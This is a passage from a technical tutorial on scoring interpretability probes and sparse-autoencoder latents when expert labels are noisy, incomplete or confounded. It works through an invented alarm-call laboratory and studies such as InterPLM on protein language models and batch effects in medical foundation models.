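The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose three experts each have a 10% error rate, a tenth of the recordings are alarm calls, and two of the three experts label a recording "alarm". The odds that it is an alarm call start at 1 to 9. Each "alarm" label multiplies them by 9 and the "other" label divides them by 9, so the final odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 0.50. If half the recordings were alarm calls, the same three labels would give a probability of 0.90.

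Su (2024), in *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification*, describes a study of radar images of Venus in which scientists marked possible volcanoes that could not be checked on site. To test one scientist, the researchers used the Dawid–Skene method to estimate the true labels from the other scientists' marks. Su also argues that several mediocre labellers can be as informative as one expert. For example, if three people label a balanced set and each is independently wrong 20% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time.

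The model assumes that experts err independently once the true label is fixed. If they all struggle with the same faint recordings, this assumption fails and the method may mistake shared errors for correct labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates the difficulty of each example along with each labeller's skill. But neither model can detect when loudness sways all the experts. More recordings also can't make up for having few experts. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) estimates the best attainable balanced error and AUROC from n examples with m labels each, and proves a bound of order m^(−1/2) + n^(−1/3) on the estimation error, in which only the second term shrinks as n grows.

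### Adjudicating part of the test set

A panel can settle the label of a recording with better evidence, such as slow playback and video, preferably without seeing the probe's answer. This is called adjudication. To pin down an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the laboratory would have to adjudicate

1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² ≈ 384

randomly chosen recordings, nearly the whole test set. For a margin of 5 points it would need 138, but the corrected accuracy could then lie anywhere from 0.90 to 1. If errors cluster in a few animals, it would need more.

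With a test set this small, it makes more sense to score the probe directly on the adjudicated labels. On 138 recordings, this gives its accuracy to within about 3.6 points and does not require independent errors. The laboratory can do better by choosing which recordings to adjudicate, an approach related to the selective re-checking of noisy test labels in *Active Testing* by Nguyen, Ramanan and Fowlkes (2018). It could adjudicate all 56 recordings on which the probe and the expert disagree, and might find the probe right on 38 of them. It could then adjudicate a random 100 of the 344 on which they agree, since only agreements can reveal mistakes that the probe shares with the expert. If it finds no shared mistakes in those 100, at most about ten of the 344 are likely to be wrong, which puts the probe's accuracy on these 400 recordings between 0.93 and 0.955.

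*TamilEOT* (2026) reports a check of this kind on telephone speech, where the label is whether the speaker has finished a turn. Each clip has labels from two sources, and a listener checked 197 clips. The dataset's labels were 99.3% correct where the sources agreed and 93.5% correct where they differed. Weighted by how common the two cases are in the test set, their overall accuracy was 97.1%. The best model scored 86.13%, which would correct to about 88% if the label errors were random and equally common in both classes, so wrong labels explain little of its shortfall. On a second hearing, three of the listener's 197 judgements turned out to be wrong.

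## Reading the score when expert labels are missing

Experts may mislabel some recordings and never get to others. Suppose the invented laboratory's labels now come from field notes, in which observers wrote "alarm" whenever they noticed an alarm call and otherwise wrote nothing. A recording without a label may then be another kind of call or an alarm call that nobody noted. Such data are called positive-unlabelled because some of the positives have labels and everything else is an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives.

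Biological databases have the same form. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) points out that the Gene Ontology rarely records that a protein lacks a function. This is hard to establish because experimenters usually test one protein at a time, and a protein may do something in one setting that it doesn't do in another. Users of these databases therefore make the open-world assumption that a missing annotation is not evidence that the function is absent. Under the opposite, closed-world assumption, anything not listed is taken to be false, as when a train missing from a railway timetable doesn't run.

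The gaps in expert labels can be large. Škunca and Dessimoz (2015), in *Phylogenetic Profiling*, counted 7,666 Gene Ontology terms that can apply to proteins of bacteria and other prokaryotes. In 2013, only 1,093 of these had enough annotations for their prediction method.

### How missing labels change each score

Suppose the observers labelled a random 600 of the 1,000 alarm calls among the 10,000 recordings. A probe flags 1,000 recordings, of which 900 are alarm calls. About 60% of those 900, or 540, have a label. Counting unlabelled recordings as negatives gives 540 hits and 460 false alarms, although only 100 of the 460 are mistakes.

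| | All 1,000 alarm calls labelled | 600 labelled at random |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The probe finds 540 of the 600 labelled alarm calls. Missing labels don't change recall, because the labelled calls are a random sample of all alarm calls. Measured precision is the true precision multiplied by the share of alarm calls that have a label, so dividing 0.54 by 0.6 gives the true value, 0.9.

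The AUROC hardly moves because alarm calls are rare. Let α be the share of true alarm calls among the unlabelled recordings, here 400/9,400 or 0.043. This share is the β of the earlier correction for wrong labels. Every "alarm" label is now right, so that correction reduces to

AUC_pu = (1 − α) × AUC + α/2

where AUC_pu is the AUROC calculated on the positive-unlabelled data. Solving for the true value gives

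AUC = (AUC_pu − α/2) / (1 − α)

and (0.95 − 0.021)/0.957 is 0.97.

Jain and colleagues derive the formula from the ROC curve itself, which plots recall γ against the false positive rate η for every possible cut-off. With positive-unlabelled data, the horizontal axis shows the share of unlabelled recordings that the probe flags, which is η_pu = αγ + (1 − α)η. The area under the curve is then

∫ γ dη_pu = α ∫ γ dγ + (1 − α) ∫ γ dη = α/2 + (1 − α) × AUC

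The same relation gives the false positive rate at a single cut-off. The probe flags 460 of the 9,400 unlabelled recordings, so η_pu is 0.0489, and the false positive rate is (0.0489 − 0.043 × 0.90)/0.957 = 0.011, or 100 mistakes among 9,000 other calls. Jain and colleagues also give a formula for precision, αγ/η_pu. They treat the labelled examples as a separate sample, so here the formula gives the precision among unlabelled recordings only, which is 360/460, or 0.78.

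The gap between precision and the AUROC widens as the number of labels falls. If the observers had labelled only 100 of the 1,000 alarm calls, the measured precision would be 0.09 and the measured AUROC 0.93. Missing labels lower the AUROC more when the concept is common. If half of the recordings were alarm calls and 60% of those had labels, a true AUROC of 0.97 would be measured as 0.84.

Missing labels also affect any probe trained on the labelled data, because it learns to predict whether a recording has a label rather than whether it is an alarm call. If the labels cover a random 60% of alarm calls, a well-calibrated probe gives each recording 0.6 times the right probability. A cut-off of 0.5 then selects only recordings whose true probability is above 0.83. The ranking is still correct, and dividing the probabilities by 0.6 corrects them so that the cut-off works as intended.

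All of these corrections require the labelled positives to be a random sample of all positives. Saunders and Freitas (2022), in *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers*, call this the "selected completely at random" assumption. They reviewed 51 papers that proposed methods for positive-unlabelled data. Most avoided the problem by taking fully labelled data, hiding some labels during training and scoring against the full set. Five reported an F1 score using only data with genuinely missing labels, and none mentioned that the score depended on the random-sample assumption.

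### Estimating how many positives are missing

The laboratory doesn't know α, but it can put an upper limit on it. The probe flags 90% of the labelled alarm calls, so if those are a random sample of all the alarm calls, it flags about 90% of the unlabelled ones as well. It flags 460 unlabelled recordings, so even if every one were an alarm call, there could be no more than about 460/0.90 = 511 unlabelled alarm calls.

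A stricter cut-off can tighten the limit. Suppose half of the labelled alarm calls and 200 unlabelled recordings score above 0.99, and no other kind of call scores that high. The limit is now 200/0.50 = 400, which is the true number of unlabelled alarm calls.

The laboratory cannot tell from its data that this last condition holds. Perhaps 50 of the 200 recordings are really another kind of call that sounds exactly like an alarm call. There would then be only 150/0.50 = 300 unlabelled alarm calls, and every score in the dataset would be the same. In general, the unlabelled recordings follow the distribution

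f(x) = α f₁(x) + (1 − α) f₀(x)

where f₁ describes alarm calls and f₀ describes all other calls. The labelled recordings reveal f₁ and the unlabelled ones reveal f, but nothing reveals f₀ separately. One can always lower α and move the leftover part of f₁ into f₀ without changing f. The data therefore determine only the largest possible α, which is the minimum of f(x)/f₁(x).

To get a single answer, most estimators assume that f₀ is not itself a mixture containing f₁, a condition called irreducibility. In practice, this means some kinds of recording are almost always alarm calls. Some methods then read α off the slope at the end of the ROC curve. Elkan and Noto use a simpler method, but make the stronger assumption that positives and negatives never overlap. They fit a calibrated classifier to predict whether an example has a label, and average its predictions over the labelled positives.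 Under their assumption, this average is the share of positives with a label, here 0.6.

Jain and colleagues tested their corrections on twelve standard datasets where they had hidden the labels on purpose. With the true α, the corrected AUROCs were very accurate. With estimated values, the corrections still helped overall, but not in every case. On the Bank dataset, the true AUROC was 0.884 and the uncorrected one was 0.842. Correcting with the true α left an average error of 0.007, while correcting with an estimated α left 0.115, almost three times the uncorrected error. The estimation procedure also allowed for wrong positive labels, and its combined error averaged 0.24. An error that large in α would push the laboratory's corrected AUROC above 1. Jain and colleagues recommend reporting the uncorrected score alongside the corrected one.

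### When experts label only the clearest cases

Observers in the field are more likely to notice a loud call nearby than a faint one far away. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 alarm calls are clear and 400 are faint, and the observers labelled exactly the clear ones. The laboratory compares two probes, each of which wrongly flags 100 other calls. Probe A finds 588 of the clear alarm calls and 120 of the faint ones, and probe B finds 540 of the clear ones and 360 of the faint ones.

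| | Probe A, observed | Probe A, true | Probe B, observed | Probe B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

Probe A looks better than probe B on all three observed scores but is worse on all three true ones. Its recall is overstated by 27 points because nobody labelled the calls it tends to miss. Probe B finds those calls, but they count as false alarms, which lowers its precision. Dividing the observed precision by the labelled share doesn't correct the problem, since it gives probe A an impossible precision of 0.73/0.6 = 1.21. With a milder bias, the same division would give a wrong value that looked plausible.

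The correction for the AUROC fails for a similar reason. It assumes that a labelled alarm call outranks an unlabelled one half the time. If the labelled calls are the clear ones, they will usually outrank the unlabelled ones, and each such pair counts as a success in the observed AUROC.

Labelled proteins are not a random sample. According to Youngs and colleagues, curators often copy annotations from one protein to its evolutionary relatives, so the labelled proteins resemble one another. Results from Funk, Kahanda and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating a variety of text-mined features for automatic protein function prediction*, suggest how different unlabelled positives can be from labelled ones. They searched the literature for sentences that mention a human protein together with one of three functions, and read every sentence they found. They identified 100 proteins that appeared to have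 the function but had no label for it. Their classifier, which predicts functions from text, had found only ten of these, whereas its recall on labelled proteins was about 0.44 for the same broad kinds of function.

The comparison is rough, because very general functions are easy to predict and raise that average. Also, drug binding had the most unlabelled cases, and many of the sentences about it described proposed binding sites without experimental support. Still, most of the missing labels here belonged to proteins that the classifier had missed, even though people often cite missing labels as a reason to think a model is better than its score.

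### InterPLM: protein latents scored against an incomplete database

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) is the best-known test of this kind on a protein model. It studied the smallest version of ESM-2, a language model that learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers, each of which represents every amino acid by 320 activations, or "neurons". Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five million sequences to rewrite these activations as 10,240 latents per layer, without using any annotations.

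The labels came from Swiss-Prot, the part of the UniProt protein database that experts curate by hand. Simon and Zou took 50,000 of its proteins and converted their annotations into 433 yes-or-no concepts for single amino acids, such as "belongs to a zinc finger" or "belongs to a binding site". They then matched latents to concepts as follows:

1. Rescale each latent so that its highest value is 1, and count it as "on" above a cut-off. They tried five cut-offs between 0 and 0.8.
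2. Calculate precision per amino acid: of all the amino acids where the latent is on, the share that have the concept.
3. Calculate recall per domain: of all the annotated stretches, the share in which the latent is on at least once.
4. Combine the two into F1, and select every latent–concept pair with an F1 above 0.5 on half of the proteins.
5. Score the selected pairs on the other half, and count those that exceed 0.5 again.

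Measuring recall per domain instead of per amino acid can greatly raise a latent's score. One latent responds to just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long. It was on in all 45 such domains in the test set and nowhere else, so its precision was perfect, but its recall per amino acid was only 0.011. Its F1 would be 0.02 using recall per amino acid, but is 1 using recall per domain. Recall per domain is a reasonable way to test whether a latent detects a kind of domain, but it cannot show that the latent marks where the domain begins and ends.

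In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The latents covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons 15. Part of the gap in matches arises because the SAE has 32 times as many latents as the layer has neurons. The match rates were 25% for latents and 14% for neurons. The number of concepts covered is more informative, because eighteen latents that respond to the same domain add only one concept. It still favours the SAE somewhat, since each concept can match any of 10,240 latents but only 320 neurons.

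As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, trained new SAEs on the scrambled model and repeated the matching. Hundreds of latents still responded to a particular amino acid, such as glycine, because each amino acid's identity is part of the input and even a scrambled network preserves it. No latent matched any of the more complex biological concepts, so finding those concepts depended on the trained weights.

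The control doesn't deal with the problem of evolutionary relatives described earlier. Simon and Zou sampled their proteins at random and split them in half, so a latent that responds to a family could pass the test for any domain the whole family shares. In a later study of the same model, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) reduced this problem by grouping Swiss-Prot proteins that were at least 30% identical and taking at most one from each group.

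The study later appeared in *Nature Methods*. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) cites that version and gives 2,309 matched latents instead of 2,548. The counts of 46 neurons and 143 concepts are unchanged. The lower latent count barely changes the comparison with neurons.

A different SAE can change the result more. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring method to 476 concepts. They matched 72 and 95 concepts with two other kinds of SAE on the 8-million-parameter model, and 233 with each kind on the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. A concept may therefore go unmatched because a particular SAE failed to separate it out, not because the model lacks it.

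Missing annotations lower these counts too. If a latent is on in every example of some domain and nowhere else, but Swiss-Prot has labelled only a random 60% of those examples, the latent's precision is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.75, which is still above the 0.5 threshold for a match. Its F1 would fall below 0.5 only if more than two thirds of the labels were missing. For a latent that also makes some real mistakes, fewer missing labels would be enough.

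Simon and Zou examined some of the apparent false positives. One latent responds to a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif that binds metal ions. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif for the exception. Other databases also confirmed a similar case, found with a latent for peptidase S1 domains. A third latent suggested binding sites in bacterial enzymes that attach sugars, but these remain unconfirmed.

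For the two confirmed cases, InterPro shows only that the motif or domain occurs somewhere in the protein, which may not be where the latent was on. InterPro also pools annotations from other databases, including UniProt, so it is not an independent experiment. Reviewers who discussed *InterPLM* on PREreview, a site for comments on preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no label and whether BLAST, the standard search for similar sequences, would have suggested the same annotation. If BLAST would have, the latent would be of little use for filling gaps in the database, but the case would still be evidence that the model has learned the motif.

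Simon and Zou conclude that false positives often indicate missing annotations, but three chosen examples cannot show how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, one would need to check a random sample of the apparent false positives and count how many are right.

### Checking the unlabelled hits

For Saunders and Freitas, the ideal test is to find out the true labels of the unlabelled examples, or at least of those that the model ranks highest. The invented laboratory could ask experts to listen to all 460 unlabelled recordings that its probe flagged. A random 100 of them would do almost as well. If the experts judge 78 of these to be alarm calls, the estimated precision is

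(540 + 0.78 × 460) / 1,000 ≈ 0.90

with a margin of about 4 points, as long as the errors don't cluster in a few animals. The 100 recordings with the highest scores would be more likely to contain alarm calls, but they would make the precision look too high.

The experts should not know which recordings the probe flagged. Someone who expects to hear alarm calls will accept more of the doubtful ones, so the laboratory should mix the 100 flagged recordings with unflagged ones. Ideally, the experts will not have helped to choose the latents or write their descriptions.

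This kind of check gives little information about recall. The probe left 8,940 unlabelled recordings unflagged, and 40 of them are alarm calls. A random sample of 500 would contain about two of these calls. If the labelled recordings are a random sample, the laboratory can use the recall on labelled calls instead. Otherwise, it has to listen for many more hours or pick out the recordings most likely to contain missed calls, for example with a second model.

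How long checking takes depends on what counts as evidence. Funk and colleagues could judge 60 to 100 sentences an hour on whether they linked a protein to a function. At that speed, judging 460 recordings would take between five and eight hours, but checking a protein's function in the laboratory takes far longer. Searching the literature is quicker, but a sentence that merely mentions both a protein and a function is weak confirmation that the protein has that function. Funk and colleagues found published support for two of their classifier's apparent false positives by reading such sentences, but when they read 1,500 chosen at random, only 441, or about 30%, correctly linked the two.

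### Testing against a later release

Databases grow, so a researcher can make predictions with one release and test them on a later one. Youngs and colleagues did this to test predictions that particular proteins lack particular functions. They used human annotations from October 2010 and counted an error whenever a function they had ruled out for a protein appeared in the October 2012 release. This method requires no new experiments, and nobody can adjust the predictions to fit labels that don't exist yet.

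However, two years of new labels fill only some of the gaps. Suppose the observers go back to their archive and label a random 100 of the 400 alarm calls they had missed. The probe had flagged 90 of these, so its observed precision rises from 0.54 to 0.63, still far below 0.90. The new labels are more useful for estimating recall, because they provide a second set of positives that played no part in fitting the probe. The probe flagged 90% of them.

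New labels are rarely random either. Researchers study some proteins much more than others, and a prediction about a neglected protein may go untested for years. Predictions can also influence later labels. Bulloni and colleagues describe this problem in ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, where curators have classified some variants partly by using prediction tools. Testing those tools against ClinVar then partly compares the tools with their own output. The same could happen with a protein model if curators used its latents to fill in missing annotations.

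### Using verified negatives

If experts had confirmed that certain recordings are not alarm calls, the laboratory could calculate the false positive rate directly, and then work out precision from the recall, the false positive rate and an estimate of how common alarm calls are. Confirming negatives is feasible for sounds, but Jain and colleagues note that it is harder for proteins, because an experiment that finds no activity may have failed for some reason other than the protein being inactive.

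Youngs and colleagues instead predict which proteins are negatives for each function. Their most accurate method calculates, for each of a protein's existing annotations, how often proteins with that annotation also have the function. It averages these frequencies and picks the proteins with the lowest averages as negatives. On human proteins, this method made fewer errors than the others they tried, while treating every unlabelled protein as a negative was no better than choosing at random.

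The negatives chosen this way are the proteins least like the positives, so the two groups are easy to tell apart. If the laboratory used only recordings of rain as its negatives, even a poor probe would have almost no false positives. Such negatives can help fit a probe, but a test set should also include calls that are easy to mistake for alarms.

Škunca and Dessimoz repeated their analysis on well-studied gene products, those with at least five annotations. For these, a missing label is more likely to mean that the function is absent. But well-studied proteins may differ from the rest, just as clear calls differ from faint ones.

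### Latents that match no label

In InterPLM, the Swiss-Prot concepts accounted for fewer than 20% of the latents across layers. The others may represent unlabelled concepts, mixtures of concepts, or nothing a biologist would recognise.

Some of them surely fall outside the available vocabulary, because it is small. The main database of short linear motifs in animals, plants and other eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Labels can also be too coarse. Simon and Zou found three latents that responded to different parts of the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes.

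To describe latents without relying on a fixed list, Simon and Zou gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet information about proteins in which a latent was strongly on, weakly on or off. Claude wrote a description of the latent and then used it to predict how strongly the latent would respond to other proteins. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. Latents that matched a Swiss-Prot concept well were hardly easier to describe than the rest (the correlation between concept match and prediction accuracy was 0.11). Many unmatched latents are therefore regular enough to predict. But Claude also had the proteins' database entries, so it could have predicted well by recognising a protein family, without identifying what the latent responds to within that family.

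Setlur and colleagues compared latents with the shape of the protein chain instead. For each latent, they fitted a classifier that uses 44 measurements of the surrounding 21 amino acids, such as how sharply the chain bends, to predict where the latent is on. As a control, they shuffled the "on" positions within each protein 100 times. In the fourth layer, 92.8% of latents were significantly related to these measurements, compared with 61.5% for InterPro labels of individual amino acids.

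The share of latents that represent shapes may be lower than 93%. The 44 measurements include the local mix of amino acids, so some of the relationship may be chemical rather than geometric. A significant relationship can also be very weak. A typical latent is on at about 1% of positions, so the chance level for the score (the area under the precision–recall curve) is near 0.01, and a score only slightly higher can be significant.

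The chance level can also be high. When Setlur and colleagues used labels for whole proteins, the median F1 with shuffled data was about 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5, which is demanding for single amino acids, would barely have distinguished real matches from chance.

Adams et al. (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat latents that are useful for prediction but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. This is sensible as long as the hypotheses can be shown to be false. If the invented laboratory counted all 460 of its probe's unlabelled hits as newly discovered alarm calls, the probe would have a precision of 1, but so would a probe that flagged recordings at random.

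To test an unmatched latent, the laboratory has to turn the experts' interpretation of it into a new label. Suppose latent 41 matches no call type, and the experts who listen to its strongest examples hear a call in two parts. They should write down what counts as a two-part call before listening to anything else. Other experts can then apply that definition to recordings from new animals without seeing the value of latent 41. The laboratory can score the latent against these labels as it would for any other concept. It should also report how many latents it examined in this way and how many failed.

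## Ruling out concepts that merely occur together

Even complete and correct labels don't show which property of a recording a probe uses. Suppose the invented laboratory's animals move between a windy ridge and a quiet valley, and 80% of the alarm calls but only 20% of the other calls come from the ridge. A probe that detected only wind could classify every ridge recording as an alarm call and every valley recording as another call. It would be right on 80% of each class, for a balanced accuracy of 0.80. Using different animals for training and testing doesn't help, because the animals in both sets use both sites.

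The laboratory's own probe got 344 of the 400 test recordings right. By site, its results might look like this:

| | Alarm calls right | Other calls right | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 152 of 160 (95%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 0.725 |
| Valley | 20 of 40 (50%) | 152 of 160 (95%) | 0.725 |
| Both sites | 172 of 200 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) | 0.86 |

A wind detector would have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at each site. The probe is therefore detecting something besides wind, but much less than 0.86 suggests. Plain accuracy would have hidden the problem because it is also 0.86 (172 out of 200) at each site.

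### Scoring within sites and balancing the data

The balanced accuracy of 0.725 slightly understates how well the probe separates the classes. If wind raises the probe's score for every ridge recording by the same amount, it pushes some of them over the cut-off without changing their order, so the AUROC within each site stays the same. If the scores of each class follow bell curves of equal width, the table implies an AUROC of 0.88 at each site, and using a separate cut-off for each site would raise the balanced accuracy to 0.79.

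Scoring within sites depends on rare combinations of site and call type. The valley has only 40 alarm calls, so the 50% for them has a margin of error of about 15 points, or more if the calls come from only a few animals. The check also misses any confound that varies within a site. If animals on the ridge give most of their alarm calls on windy days, a code that detects only wind will score above 0.50 even on the ridge alone.

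The laboratory can also balance the training data so that the recording site no longer helps the probe predict call type. Its 8,000 training recordings include 640 alarm calls from the ridge and 160 from the valley, along with 1,440 other calls from the ridge and 5,760 from the valley. Keeping equal numbers of all four kinds would leave only 640 recordings. The laboratory could instead keep all the recordings and count each valley alarm call and each ridge non-alarm call four times. Site and call type are then unrelated in the weighted data, but the 160 valley alarm calls have a large influence on the fit. Balancing also doesn't correct for confounds that nobody recorded.

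### What the code adds beyond the confound

A third check is to give the probe the confound and measure how much the code improves its predictions. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the gain as

Perf([B; z]) − Perf([B; 0])

where B is the baseline information (here the site), z is the code, and Perf is the score of a probe on the two joined together. In the second term, zeros take the place of the code. The more common comparison is Perf(z) − Perf(B), which penalises a code for lacking what the baseline already supplies.

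Suppose a code contains no trace of the site but identifies the call type correctly 80% of the time at both sites. In a balanced set, the code and the site each provide 0.28 bits of information about the label, so the common comparison gives zero. Conditional probing gives 0.18 bits, because the two together predict the label better than the site alone. Measured in accuracy, the gain would be zero, because both call types are equally likely when code and site disagree, so a probe that has both is still right only 80% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues use the negative of the cross-entropy loss, which also rewards a probe for being more confident when it is right.

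One test of conditional probing used ELMo, with each word's context-free vector as the baseline. In the common comparison, the first layer above these vectors added 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second layer added 0.16. With conditional probing, they added 0.22 and 0.20. The gap between the layers shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02, so about half of what the second layer seemed to have lost was information that the word itself already supplied.

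If B measures the confound badly, conditional probing can count the code's information about the confound as information about the concept. Suppose 10% of the sites in the laboratory's logbook are wrong, and the code detects wind perfectly but contains nothing else about the call. The code then adds 0.10 bits beyond the logbook, only because it corrects the logbook's errors.

### Scanners and hospitals in learned codes

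Medical data often come from several hospitals with different equipment and different mixes of patients. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) examines the codes of two brain-scan models, BrainLM, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of a scan, and SwiFT, which learns by comparing scans. One of the datasets, ADHD-200, has 760 children and young people from nine sites, counting three batches from Peking University separately. Tao and colleagues trained classifiers on the frozen codes to predict either the site or an ADHD diagnosis.

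They also tried ComBat, a standard correction that shifts and rescales each entry of the code so that its average and spread match across sites. The first two rows below follow from the number of patients and controls at each site, and the others are their results:

| | Site accuracy | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the commonest answer | 28% | 64% |
| Know the site and nothing else | 100% | 67% |
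| BrainLM, logistic regression | 94% | 65% |
| SwiFT, logistic regression | 89% | 70% |
| BrainLM after ComBat, logistic regression | 27% | 65% |
| SwiFT after ComBat, logistic regression | 31% | 60% |
| BrainLM after ComBat, nonlinear classifier | 64% | 68% |

Two of the sites contributed only healthy controls, and at a third most participants were patients. Someone who knew only each participant's site could therefore diagnose participants as accurately as BrainLM. SwiFT did slightly better, but the percentages imply a test set of 228 scans, so its three-point lead is about one standard error.

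ComBat reduced the linear classifiers' accuracy at identifying the site to roughly chance, but the nonlinear classifier still identified it 64% of the time. Tao and colleagues describe diagnosis prediction as essentially unaffected. That fits BrainLM's results, but SwiFT's linear score fell by ten points, to below the score for always answering "control". SwiFT's earlier score may have depended on the site, or ComBat may have removed some real information about diagnosis along with the site information. Either can happen when site and diagnosis are related.

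They then made the confound as strong as possible by using only controls from Peking and only patients from a site called KKI. SwiFT's codes predicted diagnosis with 100% accuracy, and did so again with the groups swapped. Accuracy had been only 77% within one Peking batch and 72% within KKI, where always answering "control" would score 72% and 73% respectively. The same codes also distinguished Peking controls from KKI controls perfectly, so the 100% scores are not evidence that the codes capture ADHD.

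Images of stained tissue have the same problem, because laboratories cut, stain and scan samples differently. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the code and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. By chance, a fifth of these would come from the same hospital as the image, but for one model, Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a case where a classifier labelled clearly malignant tissue as normal because it associated the hospital with healthy samples.

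One can measure how much a probe relies on the hospital by varying the association between hospital and diagnosis in its training data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) did this in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, using a protocol from Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. They built training sets in which the association rose from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each hospital supplies one class), while the size of the set and the share of each class and hospital stayed the same. They tested every probe on balanced data, so any fall in its score came from relying on the hospital.

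They report the share of above-chance accuracy lost, averaged over the whole range. Falls from 0.95 to 0.79 and from 0.60 to 0.50 both remove about 17% of the starting accuracy, but the first removes 35% of the above-chance part and the second removes all of it. For prostate biopsies from two hospitals, the average loss ranged from 6.5% with codes from the model MOOZY to 24.5% with codes from Prov-GigaPath.

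Grisi and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no probe. For each image they find the five nearest images with the same diagnosis from another hospital, at an average distance d_same, and the five nearest with a different diagnosis from the same hospital, at an average distance d_diff. The margin is

(d_diff − d_same) / (d_diff + d_same)

and a negative value means that the hospital outweighs the diagnosis around that image. On lymph-node tissue, the median margin was negative for seven of 20 models. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy when hospital and diagnosis were related in training (rank correlation 0.88). The calculation requires hospital labels, so it cannot reveal a confound that nobody has thought of.

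### Testing at a site the probe has never seen

The invented laboratory could also record at a third site, a forest, and test the probe there without refitting it. Having learned to detect wind on the ridge would then help the probe little. But a low score could also come from something else in the forest, such as echoes that shift all the codes, as a new drawing style did in the cartoon scenes. A high score could also mislead if the same confound were present at every site, for example if alarm calls were always louder than other calls.

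The prostate biopsies show how these causes mix. On samples from a hospital outside the training data, Prov-GigaPath's average loss in accuracy was only 10.7%, less than half its loss on the original hospitals. The loss was small because the probe had hardly any accuracy to lose, not because it was robust. Its balanced accuracy at the new hospital was only 0.548 even when hospital and diagnosis were unrelated in training. A test at a new site is the right one for a claim about new sites, but balanced data from the known sites are more informative about whether a probe uses a particular confound.

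### Text concepts with an adjustable correlation

The confound can also be another concept. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with sentences from an artificial grammar, which labels each one for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They controlled how often positive sentiment and science occurred together by repeating sentences that had both. They then fitted probes and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

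Mueller and colleagues scored each method by how strongly its best single output correlated with each concept on test sentences. For probes this output is the weighted sum, and for SAEs it is one latent. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.5 and then declined, though they stayed above the SAEs' scores up to 0.9. One unusual SAE, which learns from the differences between the activations of paired sentences, kept a steady score up to 1.0. They note that no method can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, so this result presumably depends on that SAE's assumption that only a few concepts change between paired sentences.

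This experiment varied only the data for the probes and SAEs, not the language models, so it shows how a correlation affects the tools used to read a code. A VAE trained on correlated data might merge the two concepts in the code itself, which would be harder to undo.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether the latents that tracked single concepts could also change those concepts one at a time. They set the best latent for a concept to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every concept's log-odds. Selectivity is the size of the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the sizes of the effects on all the others. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs. Since each sum covers seven to nine other concepts, the average effect on each of them was about half as large as the intended effect at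 0.25, and about 15% as large at 0.84.

These side effects looked similar at training-data correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, so correlated data was not their main cause. Interactions between latents did not cause them either, because changing two latents together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98). A latent can therefore cleanly indicate one concept in the input and still alter several when changed. The study used probes on the final layer as a proxy for the model's output, and its grammar covers only a narrow range of English.

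### Combinations that are missing from the training data

Correlated concepts still sometimes occur apart, and a probe can learn from those cases. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that if the code is in superposition, both linear probes and SAEs will fail on combinations of concepts that never occur in training.

A small invented case shows the mechanism. Suppose a code has two latents and represents three things, at most two of which are present at once. An alarm call adds (1, 0) to the code, wind adds (0, 1) and rain adds (−1, −1). The training recordings include every permitted combination except an alarm call in the rain:

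| Present | Code | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | No |
| Wind | (0, 1) | No |
| Rain | (−1, −1) | No |
| Wind and rain | (−1, 0) | No |
| Alarm | (1, 0) | Yes |
| Alarm and wind | (1, 1) | Yes |
| **Alarm and rain (not in training)** | **(0, −1)** | **Yes** |

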